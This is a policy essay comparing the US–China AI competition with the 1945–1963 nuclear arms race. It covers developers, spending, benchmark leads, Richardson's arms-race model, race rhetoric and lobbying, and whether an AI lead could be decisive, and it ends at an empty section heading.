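# The US–China AI Race and the Early Nuclear Arms Race: Private Developers, Speed and Diplomacy

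## The two contests and the argument that separates them

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Politicians, historians and company executives often compare this contest with the early nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, from 1945 to their first agreements in 1963. In an arms race, rival states build up military power mainly in response to each other. The usual remedy is arms control, in which the rivals agree to limit what they build, hold or use.

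Writers draw opposite lessons from the comparison. Optimists argue that Washington and Moscow signed limits on their weapons despite deep distrust, so Washington and Beijing can do the same with AI. Pessimists answer that competing companies build AI, and that it changes faster than governments negotiate.

### The early nuclear arms race

The US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* starts in December 1938, when the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Eight months later Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction of such splittings might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that German physicists were working on uranium too. Roosevelt approved production of an atomic bomb in January 1942. The army ran the effort, the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people, according to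 the National Park Service. On 16 July 1945 its scientists tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered five days later, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Soviet test had a yield of about 20 kilotons, equal to 20,000 tons of TNT. According to the Titan Missile Museum's *Cold War Timeline*, Soviet spies had stolen plans from the Manhattan Project, and the test came years earlier than Americans had predicted. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered faster work on a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei and releases far more energy. The United States exploded the first such device,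 code-named "Mike", at a Pacific atoll on 31 October 1952. The Department of Energy gives its yield as 10.4 megatons, roughly 500 times that of the 1949 Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

At first only aircraft could deliver a bomb, so a defender might have hours of warning. The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour, removed most of that warning time. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM launch in August 1957, and on 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A state that could launch a satellite could eventually send a warhead almost anywhere. Ballistic missiles immediately became the Eisenhower administration's top priority, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles,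 1959-2008* (2009). The first American ICBM entered service in 1959.

Meanwhile, the number of warheads grew rapidly. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | US warheads | US total yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
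|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 |

The United States had 9 nuclear warheads in 1946 and 170 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* by the nuclear weapons analyst Robert Norris (2013). In 1960 the United States held more than eleven warheads for every Soviet one, a lead that is hard to explain only as a response to the Soviet Union. Norris names competition between the American armed services as one cause, because nuclear weapons "were the things to have" and each service wanted its own.

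Limits on nuclear testing came late. Both sides informally stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. On 5 August 1963, almost eighteen years after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which continued.

### Who builds frontier AI

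A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. To train one, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its output. Compute is the industry's term for the computing power used to train and run models.

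A model's weights have no good counterpart in nuclear weapons. They are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Three companies lead AI development in the United States: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, are trying to join them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The best-known Chinese startups are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.AI abroad. The internet giants Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also build models.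 *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and counts recent GLM and Kimi models among a series of striking open-weight releases.

### Who pays

Five American companies expect to put as much as $828 billion into capital projects in 2026, a category that includes data centres and the chips inside them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, breaks the sum down:

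- Amazon: $220 billion
- Alphabet, Google's parent company: up to $205 billion
- Microsoft: about $170 billion
- Meta: up to $145 billion
- SpaceX: up to $88 billion

The United States will spend roughly $1 trillion on defence in the same fiscal year, so the two totals are getting close. Chang (2026) estimates in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that, excluding SpaceX, the other four companies are spending nearly three times what they spent two years ago. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list because they rent much of their compute from companies that are.

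Chinese companies spend about a sixth as much. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, projects 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of Chinese AI capital spending this year, double the 2025 figure but only 15 to 20 percent of the American level. Revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of that Chinese spending, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). All Chinese models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic report. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

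Technology giants in both countries can no longer pay for all of this spending out of their ordinary business. American companies cover the shortfall mostly by selling bonds. Rhodium Group found that five of them raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies rely on share sales and bank loans, so a fall in the Chinese stock market hurts them more directly.

Government money plays a small part in American AI. Washington spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. Private investment in China was only $12.4 billion that year, but the state plays a larger part there. Goldman Sachs, in a note reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, attributes a large part of China's AI-related capital spending to the government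 and cites a plan to invest 2 trillion yuan, about $300 billion, in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Rhodium Group expects the most aggressive state investment to go into chips rather than the frontier labs. Even if the whole 2 trillion yuan were added to Rhodium's figure, at about $60 billion a year, the Chinese total would be only about a quarter of the American one.

Dollar figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because data centres cost much less to build in China. Everlyn and colleagues put US data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts and China's at more than 24, or about 43 percent as much. They note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, so no single figure deserves much confidence.

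The chips inside those buildings differ too. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, and Chinese developers had been getting round this by renting them in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on these rentals too. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), the change soon put Z.AI behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

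### Who leads

The United States leads, and by more than it did at the start of the year. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 65 points and MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, in twelfth with 47. In January the gap was 4 points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complicated tasks, where Chinese models do worse. New American releases then widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. Chinese models have also lost their reputation for being cheap. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at a cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57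 at $1.01.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. That is hard to reconcile with the 18-point deficit in December, which is 28 percent of the leader's score. The December figure is also newer and based on named models.

The catch-up lag is the time between one side reaching a capability and its rival matching it. Test scores are a poor guide to this lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. The Soviet Union took four years to match the atomic bomb and three to match the hydrogen bomb.

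### The argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares America's current lead in AI to its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, while acknowledging that the analogy is imperfect. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He wants a détente centred on AI arms control, though there is little sign of one so far.

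Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs also finds the comparison useful in some ways, but *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) identifies a difference in government control. Governments built nuclear weapons and controlled them tightly, whereas Washington has less control over the private companies that drive AI. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, raised the same problem in his last days in office. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he believed the government would somehow have to join forces with the companies, in an effort that would make the Manhattan Project "seem tiny".

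Step by step, the pessimists' argument runs like this:

1. **The contest resembles an arms race.** Each government treats the other's progress in AI as a threat and as a reason to go faster. One complication is that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that the whole economy uses, as it uses electricity. Companies would build a good deal of it with no foreign rival in sight.
2. **Each side believes a lead would be decisive.** In the extreme case the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. People who expect this usually expect it from superintelligence, in the sense of AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used that word for AI in general.)
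3. **Companies, not states, do the building.** A president can order a government laboratory to stop. To stop a private company, the president needs a law, a contract or the company's consent, and competitors may carry on regardless.
4. **Capability changes within months.** One common yardstick is a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time.
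5. **Software is hard to verify.** Verification means the ways in which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. AI also has low distinguishability, which is to say that an outsider cannot easily tell military from civilian use.
6. **Agreements take years.** Governments can sometimes manage a confidence-building measure sooner. This is a voluntary step, such as a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what anyone may build.

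Therefore governments will coordinate on AI safety too late or not at all.

The predictions that an agreement will come "too late" and that it will come "not at all" rest on different premises, so evidence could refute one without refuting the other. If both sides expect the leader to win everything, neither has much reason to stop, and talks will fail however long they last. An agreement will come too late if negotiators simply work more slowly than developers and finish the text after the systems it describes have gone out of use.

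The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals who each hoped for a decisive lead, so those features alone don't distinguish the AI race from the nuclear one. Norris lists the belief that technical superiority brings security as one reason the nuclear race continued, and adds that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance. The two governments still signed a treaty. The contrast therefore has to come from private control, speed and the difficulty of inspecting software.

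The point about speed also wrongly assumes that an agreement must describe the technology so closely that the agreement goes out of date when the technology does. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in certain places, whatever the design of the bomb, so it kept its meaning as designs changed.

Sullivan (2026), a former official, grants in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the nuclear analogy has some merit, but lists five differences. First, missiles and warheads have signatures that inspectors can detect and count, while counting algorithms, let alone working out everything a given algorithm can do, is "quite another" matter. Second, a fairly clear line separates peaceful nuclear power from nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience of policing it, but the same AI model that speeds up scientific research can also help to kill.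 Third, arms control dealt chiefly with states that threatened other states, whereas AI adds threats from groups such as terrorists and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their creators did not intend. Fourth, in the United States at least, many competing private companies drive AI development, so more parties have to take part in any discussion of the risks. Fifth, the technology itself is uncertain. Some experts regard AI as a "normal" technology that will take decades to spread fully, and others expect an explosion of superintelligence within a few years; with nuclear weapons, Sullivan writes, "you basically knew what you were dealing with". Sullivan still sees a point in talks, and argues that Washington and Beijing should start at once because the nuclear framework took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain.

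## Whether the AI contest is an arms race

Pessimists start from the premise that the United States and China are in an arms race over AI. Officials in Washington often say so, but most scholars who have examined the claim reject it. They disagree partly because people use "race" to mean at least four kinds of competition.

### Four kinds of competition

The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a strict definition of an arms race in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI. Wallace required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an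 arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. The classic cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the US–Soviet nuclear race.

In a commercial race, companies compete for customers and revenue. In an innovation race, competitors try to make a discovery first, as with a patent, and the first to succeed gets most of the reward.

Countries also compete to adopt a general-purpose technology in their economies and armed forces. The inventor doesn't necessarily win, but the stakes can be enormous. Scharre's example is the industrial revolution. From 1830 to 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

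The United States and China arguably pass Wallace's tests of comparable strength and entangled policies. They fail on money. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 percent of the total. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and called that "not even a priority". The Pentagon's own request for AI money did rise from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). That is about 31 percent a year, easily an arms-race rate, but on a sum too small to move the whole budget. (Bloomberg's figure for 2020 is six times the Pentagon's for 2021, which suggests how loosely anyone counts military AI.)

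Wallace wrote with ships and missiles in mind, though, and his test can miss AI with military uses because private companies pay for most AI development. A model that a company trains for office work may also find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, and no defence budget will record what it cost. Scharre replies that counting private money would only weaken the case for an *arms* race, since most of that money doesn't go into weapons. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the companies, or the governments behind them, are spending because of the rival.

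### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, developed a way to pose that question in the 1930s. Let x be one side's level of arms and y the other's. For two identical rivals, his equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x grows. The term ky represents the reaction to the rival, with this side building faster the more the other side has. The term −ax represents cost, which slows building more as the arsenal grows. The last term, g, covers any reason a side would have to build weapons even if its rival had none. Richardson had standing grievances in mind.

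The race settles down if k is smaller than a, so that cost outweighs reaction. (If the rivals differ, the product of their two reaction constants must be smaller than the product of their two cost constants.) Set a and g to 1 on both sides. With k = 0.9, building stops when 0.9x − x + 1 = 0, so each side ends up at 10. With k = 1.1 the same sum comes to 0.1x + 1, which never reaches zero for any real arsenal, and both sides grow without limit. If both start from nothing, each side's arsenal develops like this:

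| Time | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

Early on, an observer could hardly tell the stable race from the runaway one.

Each side can also settle at an arsenal of 10 without any rivalry, if k = 0 and g = 10. The two cases differ once the rival is removed (y = 0), because the side with k = 0.9 then falls to 1, while the side with k = 0 stays at 10.

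For AI, the natural candidate for g is the market. American companies would probably spend nearly as much if China's AI industry vanished, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have each other to beat. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, attributes AI innovation to the profit motive and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. Chinese companies also spend only about a sixth as much as American ones, so reaction alone could explain the American total only if Americans spent at least six dollars in response to every Chinese dollar. Fear of what China might do later could justify some of that response, but the fear would have to be very strong.

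In government policy, however, the k term is easy to see. In October 2022 Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Washington then tightened the controls repeatedly, Beijing restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and the Chinese technology company Huawei set about rebuilding the chip supply chain at home. Each side was responding to the other, with trade measures rather than weapons.

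The nuclear race also had a large g, which came from rivalry between the American armed services. In the AI race, g comes from companies competing for customers. Reassurance between governments can lower k, but it doesn't slow those companies. Each government would have to restrain its own companies to slow them.

### Official claims and their critics

The view that AI is a race has support at the top of the US government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches competent humans at most mental work. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race"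 and said in it that America was racing for "global dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further than most, telling the armed forces that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite share its makers' aims.

Chinese leaders use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI is "a strategic technology", and in 2018 that China must take "the high ground" in AI's core areas. The computer scientist Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the state newspaper People's Daily.

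China's formal plans put much less emphasis on AGI. The Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Beijing also hasn't tried to pool the country's compute in one national effort, which a state-led sprint would require.

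Rendall and his co-authors conclude in their 2026 paper that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Two of those co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already reached much the same view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so the two papers are not independent opinions.

Those plans may not reveal China's full intentions. Abiri points out that Beijing's deliberations are opaque, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive rule changes. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want AGI. Low spending is also ambiguous. In Richardson's terms, a country may build slowly because it hardly reacts to its rival (a small k) or because it finds building very expensive (a large a). China is short of both advanced chips and money, and it might behave quite differently if it had plenty of chips.

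Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the idea that the United States and China are racing towards AI that will give the winner lasting dominance "the most dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that the strong version of this idea assumes AI can speed up AI research and the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. He grants that development could "plausibly" reach such a point, but denies that anyone has shown that both countries are racing to get there.

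Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race metaphor is wrong because AI has no finish line. Ideas also spread between developers, so a leader who speeds up may help its followers speed up too. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

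The lack of a finish line is a weaker objection than it seems, because the Anglo-German naval race and the nuclear race after 1949 had none either, and both are still called arms races. Arbel and Tokson do show that AI is a poor match for the space race, the Action Plan's comparison. Leakage is a better argument, though it fits late 2026 less well than 2025 because the American lead on independent tests has grown. They also accept that self-improving AI could make a lead last, but argue that shortages of power and hardware would probably slow the self-improvement.

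Sam Roggeveen discusses the same metaphor in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that America could keep superintelligence to itself any better than it kept the bomb. Roggeveen agrees that coming second mattered less in the Cold War. But he argues that it mattered a great deal who built the bomb first in the Second World War, which "would surely have turned out differently" if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had done so. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on how desperate one thinks the struggle is. Those who think it is desperate expect both countries to rush. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, for example, argues that the first country to reach AGI would gain so much that both will hurry to deploy systems they know are unsafe.

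Scharre prefers the phrase "adoption competition". He roughly estimates that the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier in using AI, so it hardly matters militarily whether OpenAI is six or twelve months ahead of a Chinese lab. He thinks it matters more who learns to use the technology well, as with tanks and aircraft. His argument is persuasive for armies and fleets but much less so for cyberwarfare, where he himself expects adoption to be fastest because software needs no new ships or factories.

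The AI contest is dangerous even if it isn't an arms race. Scharre thinks the better term is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. If one army automates its decisions to gain a few seconds and its rival does the same to keep up, both end up with less control over a war than they had before, even if neither raises its budget by 10 percent a year.

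The pessimists can therefore claim only a weaker first premise than they usually state. A very large commercial race is under way, mostly among American companies, and the US and Chinese governments watch each other's progress with alarm and adjust their policies in response. This is not an arms race in Wallace's sense, and there is little public evidence that China is sprinting to superintelligence.

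### Rivals who were far behind

A country can race hard even when its opponent is not racing. American and British physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, because Germany had a uranium project by that autumn. In 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the work. German physicists kept working on a small experimental reactor but never got it to sustain a chain reaction.

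The Allies didn't learn how far behind the Germans were until late 1944, when an American intelligence mission code-named Alsos found papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory developing the bomb, once he learned that Germany had given up on building one, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

The "missile gap" was a peacetime version of the same mistake. After the Soviet missile test and Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after seeing satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.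 The Soviet Union actually had four, and the United States had dozens. Kennedy's government nevertheless ordered a force that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and a real race followed as the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

In both cases the Americans were reacting to a threat that existed mainly in their own estimates, and they kept building after they had corrected those estimates. Such fears are not always inflated, however, since the first Soviet atomic test caught Americans by surprise.

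Some claims about Chinese AI have resembled those about the missile gap. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant government spending, since American companies now spend far more than Chinese ones.

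### How the race became an argument against regulation

The idea of an AI race with China took hold in 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the rhetoric of a race could by itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety. When the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said that America was losing the "AI arms race", Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* what the two countries were racing towards.

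Companies were already using competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests before companies released powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The lobbying is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish.

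Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, citing national security. Later that year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

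The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the race as a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. But the companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America "wins" by selling its technology to the world. If companies can cite the same race as a reason both to sell chips to China and to withhold them, it is weak support for either policy.

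The claim may still be true, since people with something to gain are sometimes right. The physicists who sought government support for bomb research in 1939 were correct that Germany had started, though the Air Force officers who wanted missiles were wrong about the missile gap. But if a company would warn of a Chinese race whether or not China was racing, its warning should not change a listener's opinion. The question then has to rest on other evidence, such as spending, plans and chips, which is mixed, as described above.

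The same caution applies to the critics. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, which also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's export controls.

The companies claim both that the United States is in a race with China and that regulation would make it lose. Abiri grants the first claim for the sake of argument but disputes that the second follows from it. Part of his case is weaker now, because he relied on a gap between American and Chinese models that had shrunk to 2 percent, and it widened in 2026. His evidence about China has held up better. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to register algorithms and pass security assessments, although Beijing dropped a stricter licensing scheme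 from the draft to help its developers. These measures were already in place when Trump cancelled Biden's safety order in January 2025 and his AI adviser, David Sacks, complained that Biden had hobbled American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

Talk of a race may also help bring one about. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, this worries the contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, more than whether the label is accurate. At least one anecdote supports their concern. Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety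 guardrails. In Richardson's model, raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 is enough to stop a race from settling down.

### What an analogy can show

Is the nuclear comparison still worth making if AI is not an arms race in the strict sense? *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make it. Hatz found them through keyword searches of academic databases and the web, and by checking the reference lists of the works she found. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory, engage closely with a nuclear case, and make recommendations.

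Hatz sorts the 43 into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These studies look at the years around the first atomic bomb, when scientists and governments were trying to control a technology they barely understood.
- **International security and strategy.** Here the subjects are deterrence, rivalry and the balance of power. One model, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the nuclear security dilemma with a patent race and finds that spending on safety can *raise* the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
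- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these works ask whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of them stress how badly the model fits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The precedent in this group is the nuclear power station and not the bomb. Some of its authors would make developers demonstrate that their systems stay below a fixed level of risk, as nuclear operators must.

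The scholars Hatz reviewed tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though military uses of AI could set one off. They also list the familiar differences between AI and nuclear weapons, such as speed and private control. Hatz's main finding is that much of the literature doesn't depend on the two cases being alike. Terms from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help to describe even how AI differs. Nuclear failures serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, seeing it as a way to lock in American dominance, and China might see an AI agreement the same way. And because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up the bomb, it is easier to propose something equally drastic for AI.

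Her sample is probably biased in favor of the analogy. Someone who thinks the comparison worthless is unlikely to study a nuclear case closely and draw recommendations from it, so her rules for inclusion would exclude many of its harshest critics. Her point about differences is still sound, and it applies directly to the pessimists. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons counts against an agreement only if it removes something that made the nuclear agreements work. For example, the fact that companies build AI matters if the 1963 treaty depended on governments owning the laboratories, but much less if it depended on governments being able to forbid a test.

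The optimists' evidence is also limited. Several scholars in the review warn that there was only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it with different choices. A single case proves that bitter rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but it is almost no help in estimating how often they will.

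## Whether a lead would be decisive, and when restraint pays

The pessimists' second premise is that each side believes a lead in AI would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead big enough to achieve "complete world domination". A state that is richer and better armed than its rivals still falls short of this if one of them can refuse its demands and survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize their nuclear weapons, and only that would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

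### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, the kind of lead that people now imagine for AI, and it brought some gains. The two bombs helped to end the war with Japan, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August contributed. On 16 August, Stalin asked for a share in occupying the Japanese island of Hokkaido. Truman refused, and Stalin called off the landing. The bomb also made Western Europe cheaper to protect. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, yet in April 1949 it promised, in the treaty that founded NATO, to defend its allies against a much larger Soviet army.

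Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference broke up without agreement. The bomb also didn't stop communist parties from taking full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia over the next few years, or from winning the civil war in China in 1949. When the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint that he might use the bomb. B-29s had dropped the bombs on Japan, but these particular aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin kept the blockade going for almost eleven months. The American monopoly may have made him more careful, since he didn't shoot down the aircraft supplying the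 city, but it didn't make him back down quickly.

Part of the explanation is that the United States at first had few bombs and only a few dozen aircraft that could carry them. Even in May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army, meanwhile, could have overrun much of Western Europe. A threat to destroy Moscow over an election in Poland was also hard to believe. Some people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Truman never ordered such an attack, and Stalin used the time to build his own bomb.

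The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect guide to AI. A developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns within days, so an AI lead might grow faster at first than the American stockpile did. But any drones, missiles or sensors that the model designed would still have to be built in factories. Another crucial difference is that China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945.

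### Whether AI could cancel nuclear weapons

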